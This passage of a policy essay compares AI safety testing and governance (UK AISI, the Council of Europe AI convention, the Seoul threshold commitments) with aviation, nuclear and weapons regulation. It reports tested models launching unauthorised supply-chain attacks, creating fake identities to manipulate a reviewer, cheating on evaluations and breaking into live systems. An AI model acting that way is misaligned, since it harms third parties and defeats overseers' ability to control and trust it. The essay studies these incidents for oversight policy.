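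Access is also different. A manufacturer that wants a certificate must let the authority inspect and fly the aircraft. Foreign authorities have leverage too, since a European airline cannot register a new Boeing type that the European regulator has not approved. AISI has no comparable approval to withhold. This became a practical problem on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first submitting it to AISI, although it had given access to similar American organisations. This was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relied on the Financial Times.

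NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, carrying a Bloomberg report, said that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities judged them secure. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* described a request not to share them with AISI before release. By 12 October the administration had reversed its position and Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that access would continue. When Bloomberg asked him how long it would last, he answered that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

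An aircraft has to meet every requirement to be certified. If anyone is still aboard after 90 seconds in the evacuation test, the manufacturer has to change something. AISI reports how often a model did something and compares it with earlier models, but no government has said what rate is too high, so developers set their own standards. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded from its own investigation that GPT-6 Astra had reached the level it calls critical for cybersecurity, and it also decided which safeguards that level required.

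An aviation authority can refuse a certificate or ground an aircraft it has already approved. American regulators kept the Boeing 737 MAX out of service for 20 months after two crashes. Neither the session statement nor the companies' memoranda gave AISI or CAISI any such power.

The American government nevertheless began to influence releases in 2026. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an executive order in June provided for a voluntary government preview of certain models before anyone else received them, and a classified threshold determines which models are covered. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. OpenAI accepted a limited rollout, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web's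 *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* argued that voluntary testing was becoming a condition of release.

If so, it lacks much of what makes certification fair to the applicant. A manufacturer seeking certification can read the requirements, see which one it failed and correct the fault, but a company asked to hold back a model may have no published standard to meet.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra

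AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets without authorisation before OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September 2026. It published its findings on 28 September.

The researchers put the model in a closed simulation, where it could not touch any live system, and gave it a security exercise with a defined scope. They switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block hacking. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that they gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, after which it proposed an attack outside the exercise.

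AISI had good reason to use a simulation, because state testers can cause some of the harm they are looking for. It ran another cyber evaluation 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and said it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

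In Astra's case, AISI looked for a supply-chain attack, in which someone hides malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra found a suitable third-party program and wrote the code. It then created fake identities and won over the person reviewing the changes by submitting harmless contributions and supportive comments under those identities. It also used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

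| Model | Share of runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

The figures come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI also tried stricter instructions that confined the exercise to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

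Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Because nobody was there to say no, its habit of asking was not useful in this test.

According to AISI, the test's main weakness is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved accordingly. The rates therefore cannot predict how often Astra would attack real software. AISI concluded only that it is "possible" the model could attempt such behaviour outside a simulation. Because the classifiers were off, the results also describe the model's tendencies more than the product customers use. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, and AISI suggested that isolation and monitoring might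 also be needed.

OpenAI's own tests had been more reassuring. OpenAI said in the document it published with the release that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both sets of results can be correct, because ordinary coding work gives a model few occasions to attack anyone, whereas AISI based its test situations on earlier incidents in which models had gone wrong. But a customer who read only OpenAI's account would have got the wrong idea of how Astra compared with Sol on unsanctioned attacks. This is the best evidence so far for Sunak's point about companies marking their own homework.

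The public could not read AISI's results until 25 days after the release began, and AISI could not have required a delay. OpenAI later chose on its own to hold back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over the same kind of behaviour.

### Whether testing needs a veto

Governments have obtained useful work from voluntary testing. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's experts found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought the flaws were harmless, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI had an interest in telling this story, but it is specific and unflattering. Companies may be less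 willing to show unfinished products to a body that can forbid their sale.

The tests are also a weak basis for a legal decision. AISI found cheating, where a model breaks a task's rules to complete it, in all of its cyber capability evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI has also shown that a model's measured ability changes with how much computing power testers allow it. A regulator with a veto would have to fix that amount in advance, and a company could reasonably object that a different amount would have produced a different result.

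A veto over release would also miss some of the danger, since the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) similarly criticises controls imposed just before release for not slowing development. One country's refusal also cannot keep a capability away for long. In mid-2026 AISI found that recent models with downloadable weights matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

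Test results can still help people who have no say over the release. After AISI's Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported. The centre also warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

Critics of voluntary testing object that developers can withhold their models. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and called for mandatory independent testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* countered that withholding one model may be an isolated decision, since AISI had still tested Astra. But the developer of a dangerous model has the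 strongest reason to keep testers away, so a record of mostly good cooperation is less reassuring than it seems. Around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in October 2026 that voluntary industry commitments are not enough, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

If a test in a simulation suggested that a model would readily attack hospitals, a government without a veto could publish the finding, warn the hospitals and appeal to the company. A cooperative company would probably delay the release, but one that was short of money or afraid of a rival might not. A veto would let the government block the release in that case.

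Aviation also gives some reason for caution about vetoes. American regulators could have blocked the 737 MAX, but they left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees and certified it, and 346 people died in two crashes. A veto depends on the quality of the examination behind it, and examination is much less mature for AI than for aircraft. The case for a general veto is therefore weak for now, although it becomes stronger as the potential harm grows.

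The case for compulsory access is stronger than the case for a veto. Newton-Rex asked for mandatory testing, which is a smaller step. A law could require developers to give an institute their models and enough time to examine them, while leaving the release decision to the developers. Nobody would have to agree on a pass mark first. Britain could pass such a law, but its main leverage over an American developer would be the threat of closing the British market to its models.

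## The Council of Europe convention: impact assessment and bans

At Bletchley, governments left themselves free to decide whether to legislate on AI. The Council of Europe was already negotiating a treaty that would oblige them to act, by law or by other means. Its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 17 May 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the ten signatories when it opened for signature on 5 September. It is the only binding text among the five sets, but by late October 2026 too few signatories had ratified it for it to enter into force.

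### Human-rights treaties as the model

The Council began this work in 2019 by asking a committee of experts whether a treaty on AI was feasible. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) describes the two options the experts set out in December 2020. An ordinary convention would impose concrete duties on states and give rights to individuals. A framework convention would lay down broad principles and leave states considerable freedom in applying them. The experts thought more states would be willing to join a framework convention, and that it would avoid detailed rules that might be premature and rigid rules that could obstruct innovation.

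The best-known framework treaties are environmental. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed in general terms to protect the ozone layer, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which limits production of the chemicals that damage it. The AI convention is also a framework treaty, and its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. But the Council of Europe had already used this form for its treaty on national minorities, and nothing suggests that the AI convention's form came from the ozone treaties.

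The convention names its precedents in the preamble. All of them concern human rights or data protection, and none is a nuclear, aviation or medicines treaty. They include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the European Convention on Human Rights, the two UN human-rights covenants of 1966, the UN conventions on the rights of children and of people with disabilities, and a 1981 Council of Europe convention on the automatic processing of personal data.

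These precedents matter more here than Resolution 1540 did at Seoul. The convention is meant to make states apply their existing obligations to what AI systems do, and its explanatory report states that it is not intended to create new human rights (Council of Europe, 2024). The older treaties therefore supply much of its content.

The explanatory report also identifies the sources of several borrowings. The drafters took the exclusion for national defence from the Council's own founding statute, and the wording on remedies from the European Convention on Human Rights, its American counterpart and a UN covenant. The report also lists the Hiroshima code among the instruments the drafters took into account and the Bletchley Declaration among those that inspired them, but both are AI texts rather than precedents.

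### What Article 16 requires

Article 16 requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The word "maintain" means that a state with adequate laws need not pass new ones.

The measures must reflect the context and intended use of a system and the severity and probability of the harm. They must apply repeatedly throughout a system's life and include monitoring and written records. States must also consider the views of people whose rights are at stake and require testing before first use and after significant changes, but both duties apply only "where appropriate". According to the Council of Europe, testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. The article gives no role to state testing institutes of the kind set up after Bletchley.

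The duty falls on the state, which may sort types of AI into risk classes itself or require the organisations that build and run the systems to assess them one by one. It may also limit individual assessments to certain categories of system, so that a company offering a spelling checker, for example, does not have to assess the product's effects on democracy.

Paragraph 4 requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium [temporary halt] or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The paragraph covers uses such as scoring citizens by their behaviour, but does not extend to halting the development of a model. A party may also choose "other appropriate measures" instead of a ban. The drafters advise governments to reserve bans for unacceptable risks, look first for milder remedies, consult the public, and review any ban so that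 they can lift it if the danger recedes.

Weapons treaties also contain bans. The Biological Weapons Convention specifies what states may not develop, produce or stockpile, whereas Article 16 does not prohibit any use of AI. The drafters gave no outside source for the paragraph on bans, so this is another resemblance rather than a documented borrowing.

### A welfare-fraud system, step by step

The Council has also produced a method for such assessments, called HUDERIA. The original proposal, the Alan Turing Institute's *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, was submitted in September 2021 and combined human-rights due diligence with methods for checking that an AI project is trustworthy. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* summary, ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and the first supporting materials in February 2026. Using the methodology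 is voluntary, and states that join the convention may adapt it or choose another.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) rates each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. It describes these as well-known concepts in human-rights assessment and cites the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights for the first three. It thus borrows an actual procedure and names the source, whereas the G7's earlier Hiroshima code only cited the same UN principles.

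Suppose a national welfare agency wants a model to flag benefit claims that look fraudulent. In this invented example, 10,000 of one million claimants are committing fraud. The model flags 8,000 of them, but it also flags 5% of the honest claimants, which is 49,500 people. About six in seven of the people it flags have therefore done nothing wrong.

The first step is a context-based risk analysis. The agency's staff write down what the system is for, what data it uses, how far humans control it and whom it may affect. They then look for conditions that make harm more likely. One is that welfare is a sensitive field. Another is that the training data may be skewed. If investigators used to check immigrants more often, the records will contain more fraud by immigrants, whatever the true rate. Busy caseworkers may also treat the score as proof of fraud.

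At this stage the staff also answer the method's "zero questions", which address whether to build the system at all. They ask whether an existing process, such as comparing claims with payroll records, would work better, whether the data are good enough, and whether someone could misuse the system. The agency may drop the project at this point. If it finds no significant risk, it can skip the remaining steps, so that the method doesn't burden harmless software.

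The second step is to consult the people affected, particularly those most at risk or with the least influence over the design. Claimants might point out that irregular earnings from casual work look like concealed income. Under the method, assessors also consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice, which is useful when nobody on the team has ever claimed benefits.

In the third step, the staff examine each harm in detail. For a wrongly suspended payment, the assessment might look like this:

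| Variable | What the staff ask | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious is the harm? | A family without income may miss its rent |
| Scope | How many people does it affect, and for how long? | Up to 49,500 honest claimants, with some groups hit harder than others |
| Reversibility | Can the agency restore people to their earlier position? | It can repay the money, but it cannot easily undo an eviction |
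| Probability | How likely is the harm? | Very likely if a flag stops payment automatically, less so if an investigator must find evidence first |

The method has no fixed formula for combining the four answers. An agency may use a numerical score, a matrix or plain judgement, so two agencies assessing the same model could reach different conclusions.

The last step is a mitigation plan, with four kinds of response in order of preference. The agency can avoid the harm by never suspending a payment solely because the model flagged the claim. It can reduce the harm by raising the score needed for a flag, though it would then catch fewer frauds. If the harm has already happened, it can restore the claimant's position by paying the arrears, or compensate for losses it cannot reverse. The staff should then repeat the assessment as circumstances change, for example after a reform of benefit rules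 makes the training data outdated.

The convention would add firmer duties in a state bound by it. Under Article 14, claimants whose rights the system could significantly affect must be able to get enough information to contest a decision and must have a way to complain to an authority. Article 16 could require the agency to test the model before launch, perhaps on past cases with known outcomes.

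Unlike most checklists, HUDERIA can lead an agency to abandon a bad system. Its weakness is that the agency that wants the system may also assess it, and no outsider has to agree with the result. The Council also published the book in April 2026 with parts of the method unfinished, including the detailed guidance on consultation.

### What changed after December 2023

The Council of Europe published a draft on 18 December 2023, and the negotiators agreed the final wording the following March. The two versions differ in several places.

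| Subject | Draft of December 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium or ban | Take measures to "put in place mechanisms" | "Assess the need" |
| Health and the environment | An article on preserving them | A mention in the preamble |
| Whistleblowers | An article on protecting them | Nothing |
| People whose rights are at risk | "Integrate" their perspective | "Consider, where appropriate" |
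| Publishing information on risk work | Required where appropriate | Written records only |
| Testing | Before first use, if appropriate | Before first use and after significant changes, where appropriate |
| Reports by states | No duty | Within two years, then periodically |

The draft wording on bans would have required a government to have some legal or administrative means of stopping a use of AI, but the final wording requires it only to consider whether a ban is needed. A state without any such means could therefore comply with paragraph 4, at least until it judged a use incompatible with human rights.

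The negotiators put disputed wording in square brackets, and in December all of Article 16 and the whole article on whistleblowers were still in brackets, so states had not accepted these stronger duties and then backed out. In the article on health, however, only the words "and the environment" were in brackets. The negotiators therefore removed a duty to preserve health that no longer seemed to be in dispute, though every provision could still be reconsidered.

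The loss of the whistleblower article matters most at AI companies, because their employees may be the only people who know that a system is dangerous. European aviation law protects staff who report safety problems, but the Hiroshima code does not, and the convention could have filled that gap. The final text is stronger on testing, however, and it now requires states to report, without which the other parties would have little to examine.

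Nobody outside the negotiations can say with confidence which governments asked for these changes. When Stoyanova asked for the preparatory papers in 2025, the committee's secretariat replied that they were not public.

### Companies and unreleased models

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a welfare agency's model. Most frontier models come from companies acting for themselves. Article 3 requires each state to address the risks from these companies' activities, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later.

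The first published draft, from June 2022, covered public and private actors and gave individuals specific rights, such as human review of a decision. By July 2023, negotiators had removed direct regulation of companies and most of those rights.

In the three declarations on record, the EU says it will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, Norway says it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, and Ukraine opts for other measures. Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish applying the obligations from taking other measures, because the state has a duty to deal with the risks either way. But outsiders can check compliance more easily when a state applies the obligations. Norwegians can compare their country's rules for companies with the treaty article by article, whereas Ukrainians have no such list to check their country's measures against.

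The Council of Europe adds that the duty does not necessarily require legislation and that voluntary measures may count. A government could therefore try to meet a binding obligation by citing a voluntary code, such as the Hiroshima code, but it would still have to show that the code addressed the risks.

Article 3 also excludes three areas, all of which affect frontier models:

- *National defence* is entirely outside the convention.
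- *National security* is optional. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Ordinary police work remains covered as long as national security is not at stake.
- *Research and development* on systems not yet available for use is outside, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

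The research exclusion covers most of the work of building a frontier model. A company can train a model and examine it in a sealed environment without coming under the convention, however capable the model is. But the drafters said that once a system is available, it should in principle comply, including in its design and development. A developer that ignored human rights during training might therefore have to correct the results later.

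The exception for risky tests could nevertheless cover some serious incidents. In June 2026, OpenAI's internal agent retrieved non-public data from Australia's Medicare portal, and an activity with that result probably has the potential to interfere with privacy. But the convention would not have helped, because it was not in force. Australia had helped negotiate it but had not signed it, and the United States had signed but not ratified it.

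The national-security exclusion could also put a model's ability to attack computer networks or help make weapons outside the convention, since governments often treat these abilities as a security matter. The convention still covers other uses of a frontier model intended for general use.

Article 16 fits frontier models poorly. The agency's staff can examine the welfare model's one intended use, but a general-purpose model has thousands, and its developer cannot foresee them all. A government could reasonably argue that a model able to help someone make a deadly virus threatens the right to life and therefore needs assessment. But the article sets no capability threshold for deciding when such a model is too dangerous to release.

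### Who checks the states

Once the convention is in force, the parties will consult in a Conference of the Parties. The Council's Secretary General calls a meeting when necessary, or when most of the parties or the Committee of Ministers ask for one. The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, propose amendments and help to settle disputes, but its recommendations are not binding. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about both public authorities and private companies.

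The convention creates no court and no agency with inspectors. States that disagree about its meaning must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. A state can leave after giving a little over three months' notice.

Most of the checking therefore happens within each country. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one body that oversees compliance independently, with adequate powers, expertise and resources. This can be an existing body, such as a data protection authority, and the drafters accept that it may be part of a government department if it is independent enough of those it oversees. A well-funded regulator could make the convention effective even if the conference rarely met, while a weak one would leave the state's own report as the main evidence of what it had done.

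The convention thus has most of what a working mechanism needs, since it requires states to act, defines what they must do, and provides for checks on whether they do it. But it sets no penalty for a state that breaks it. The other parties can criticise such a state at the conference, and that state's own courts or regulator may act if national law lets them.

### One ratification out of five

The Council of Europe convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from the Council's member states. A copy of the Dutch government's treaty database from 23 October 2026 lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention was therefore not in force on 23 October.

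The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three member states required. No individual EU country has signed, so unless some join separately, the three will have to come from elsewhere in Europe, where 15 members, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, have signed. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if four more signatories had ratified in the last week of October 2026, it could not have entered into force before February 2027.

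This pace is not unusual. The Council's framework convention on national minorities took three years to enter into force after it opened for signature in 1995. But AI changes faster than how the law treats minorities, and the conference that would consider supplements to the AI convention cannot start work until the convention is in force.

### Was the compromise worth it?

Civil-society groups objected to both the treaty and how governments negotiated it. According to Stoyanova, they complained that the participation of states such as the United States weakened the safeguards and led to the exclusion of civil society. The Council of Europe says 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. Both accounts can be true, because the negotiators also worked on the contentious issues in confidential drafting sessions.

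Stoyanova agrees that successive drafts lowered the level of protection, but she defends the general form of the final text. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the convention does not sort systems into risk categories, which in her view makes its obligations more abstract but not necessarily weaker. Her argument is persuasive for systems nobody foresaw, because a state cannot excuse itself by saying that a new kind of AI is missing from a list. It is less persuasive where a government would rather do nothing, since critics will find it harder to show that the government has breached an abstract duty.

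The case for compromise was that looser duties would attract more states. The treaty has attracted signatures from outside Europe, including those of Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. However, the only signatory to ratify it already had a detailed AI law. So far the negotiators have given up the stronger clauses without binding any government that lacked rules, although later ratifications could change that.

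The convention may also have an effect through the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the Council's member states and regularly consults other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. Stoyanova expects the AI convention's principles to help develop human-rights law in this way. The court sometimes draws on treaty provisions that the state concerned has not accepted, as it did with parts of the European Social Charter in *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008). A claimant who lost benefits because of a fraud score could therefore cite the AI convention before the court as evidence of the safeguards governments now expect, though the judges could give it little weight.

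## The Seoul documents: thresholds and weapons treaties

The Council of Europe convention gives governments no rule for deciding when a model has become too dangerous to release. Governments and companies took up that question in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, four days after the Council's ministers adopted the treaty. They settled on thresholds, which are preset levels of capability or risk that trigger safeguards or a halt. The ministers at Seoul also cited three weapons agreements but did not model the thresholds on any of them.

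### Four texts and three groups of signatories

On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on safety science, neither of which contains a threshold. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), they recognised that developers have a "particular responsibility" and, in this regard, noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies had just made. In the annex, which the UK government also published, they announced the network of safety institutes and listed monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents" among the steps they might take together.

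The United Kingdom and South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit, announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: nine from the United States, two each from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada, France and China. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text. A safety framework is a developer's policy stating which thresholds it uses and what it does when a model reaches one. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

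On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the Ministerial Statement. Chinese officials took part in the safety discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but China did not sign. The Chinese developer Zhipu had promised to set thresholds when it signed the companies' text the day before, but the Chinese government did not promise to help define any.

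Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, said that companies would set "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work out where risks become severe. These two thresholds can differ. For example, ministers would call the risk severe if a model could help a terrorist grow a dangerous virus, but its developer might still release it with filters it trusts to block such requests.

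### The weapons treaties as existing duties

In paragraph 1.2 of their statement, the ministers recognised "our role to establish frameworks" for managing the risks of frontier models in their own countries. They also acknowledged a role in identifying thresholds, together with companies, researchers and civil society. They listed factors that might matter in assessing a model, such as its capabilities, how well its safeguards resist attack and the larger system it might be built into. But they gave no figures, and recognising these roles did not commit them to carrying them out.

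In paragraph 1.3, on models that might help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, the ministers cited three agreements:

- *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). Members may not develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons or help anybody else to do so, and they must destroy any they have. They must also make these acts crimes for people under their jurisdiction. Members declare factories that handle certain chemicals, and an organisation in The Hague sends inspectors.
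- *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (1972). Members may not develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, and they must prevent such activity on their territory. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council.
- *Security Council Resolution 1540*. States need national laws to keep such weapons from non-state actors.

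The ministers did not change states' existing duties, which varied. Israel, one of the 27 countries, had signed but not ratified the chemical convention and had never joined the biological one.

The ministers did take some language from Resolution 1540, which also refers to "non-state actors" and to weapons' "means of delivery". But they used it to describe a danger, and they left out nuclear weapons, which the resolution covers.

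The ministers could also have modelled AI rules on the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it has numerical thresholds. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is also used to make plastics. If a factory makes more than 30 tonnes of it in a year, the government must declare the site, and above 200 tonnes inspectors may visit. A comparable rule for AI would list dangerous capabilities, require declarations of models that have them and allow inspections. The ministers proposed none of this. They named the convention and Resolution 1540 as precedents but copied neither mechanism.

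The Biological Weapons Convention would have been harder to adapt. Its test is whether an activity has a peaceful purpose, and a general-purpose model nearly always has one. The ministers also left open whether releasing a model that answers anyone's questions could count as helping someone make a weapon.

Paragraph 1.4 covers models that evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers cited no treaty here, and none of the three agreements would have helped much, since all three concern people or states that want weapons. The ministers said it was important to gather more data on the risks from highly capable agents.

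The companies also referred to treaties, saying that their thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". An American developer's threshold for biological weapons should therefore be consistent with the Biological Weapons Convention. What this requires in practice is unclear, because the convention does not specify how much information about growing anthrax a computer program may provide.

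### How a threshold works

In the Seoul commitments, the companies promised to set thresholds, to explain how they would keep risks below them, and to say what they would do if a model exceeded them. In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Yoshua Bengio, the scientist who led the expert report prepared for the summits, welcomed this promise to halt and said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

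OpenAI's framework and its treatment of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 show how such a promise works in practice. The framework tracks capabilities in three areas, which are biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and defines two levels in each. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, quotes the definitions. At the High level, a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, for example by helping a novice make a known biological threat. At the Critical level, it opens a new route to severe harm, for example by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

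OpenAI then tests its models against these descriptions. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations.

Somebody has to decide what a test result means before it triggers anything. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. In August, the leaders treated their doubts as reason enough for precautions. After further evaluations, OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

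A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and expanded its testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). At release, it limited access to the most powerful cyber tools. It also warned that its safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

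The last step in OpenAI's framework is a promise to "halt further development" at the Critical level, but in August the company slowed Astra's development without stopping all of it. It could argue that it had not yet declared the model Critical. It began the release two days after making that declaration, so the rating came too late to delay much. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, emphasised that the release came only a month after the pause.

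OpenAI's release of a Critical model did not break its framework, which allows release if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The Seoul commitments also allow companies to go ahead if "they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold. OpenAI also argued that more capable models can strengthen cyber defences as well as attacks. The threshold did lead the company to delay some work and restrict some users.

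*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compared 12 companies' policies, found that OpenAI described its security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. When the first Critical model arrived, outsiders therefore had no detailed public standard for checking whether OpenAI had done enough. By then OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

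Some of the extra precautions were a response to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI did not know about it for a week. Fortune (2026) reported that the company then paused new model training for two weeks, added monitoring of its agents and isolated its test environments better. Astra was not involved. No capability threshold had prompted the pause, and OpenAI seems to have learned at least as much about its safeguards from the accident as from its framework.

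### Compute, capability and risk

OpenAI's levels are capability thresholds. Governments have more often used compute thresholds, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

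A developer can work out the figure before training starts. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

This model would be just over the EU's threshold and at about an eighth of the former American one. The calculation is easy to do and hard to dispute, but it measures the computation used in training rather than how dangerous the model is. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. A compute threshold is therefore best used to decide which models to examine more closely.

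A capability threshold tracks danger more directly, but somebody has to test for the capability, and the tests can be inconclusive. A risk threshold combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. In aviation, for example, a failure that would destroy an airliner must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours.

No AI company has an equivalent. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI used a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, for misuse only. To turn either definition into a risk threshold, the company would have to add a probability, such as one chance in 100,000 a year, and then show that the risk from its model stayed below it. Engineers can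 estimate how often a valve fails from records of many valves, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes, so a company that published such a probability today would mostly be guessing.

The Seoul commitments let companies define their thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. The only firm requirement was that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

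### Limits that an authority approves

An American nuclear reactor has safety limits, for example on the temperature of its fuel. The operator proposes them, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews them and makes them part of the licence. If the reactor exceeds a limit, the operator must shut it down, notify the commission and wait for permission to restart. At Seoul, AI companies likewise agreed to set limits and to stop if they exceed them, but no authority approves the limits, and a company that has stopped may decide for itself when to resume.

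Laboratories that handle dangerous germs work under similar rules. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive publishes a list that puts each germ in one of four hazard groups. Ebola is in the highest, so a laboratory that works with it needs the strictest containment and cannot assign its own samples to a lower group.

When Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, it said that it had loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the American government's biosafety levels. This borrowing can be traced, but it appears in a company's policy and not in any of the international texts. The Seoul commitments refer to thresholds in general, and neither the companies nor the host governments named an outside source for the idea. Anthropic borrowed the system of levels but not the authority that assigns each germ to a level. In its early frameworks, it defined the lower levels in detail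 and left the fourth and above largely blank, to fill in as models improved. A biosafety authority could define its levels more fully because it was classifying germs that already existed.

### What ministers and companies delivered

The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds and dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. In firmer-sounding language, the UK government's press release said they were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The 27 countries and the EU do not appear to have made a joint proposal, and the Paris statement contains no thresholds, but this broke no promise because the ministers had only announced an ambition.

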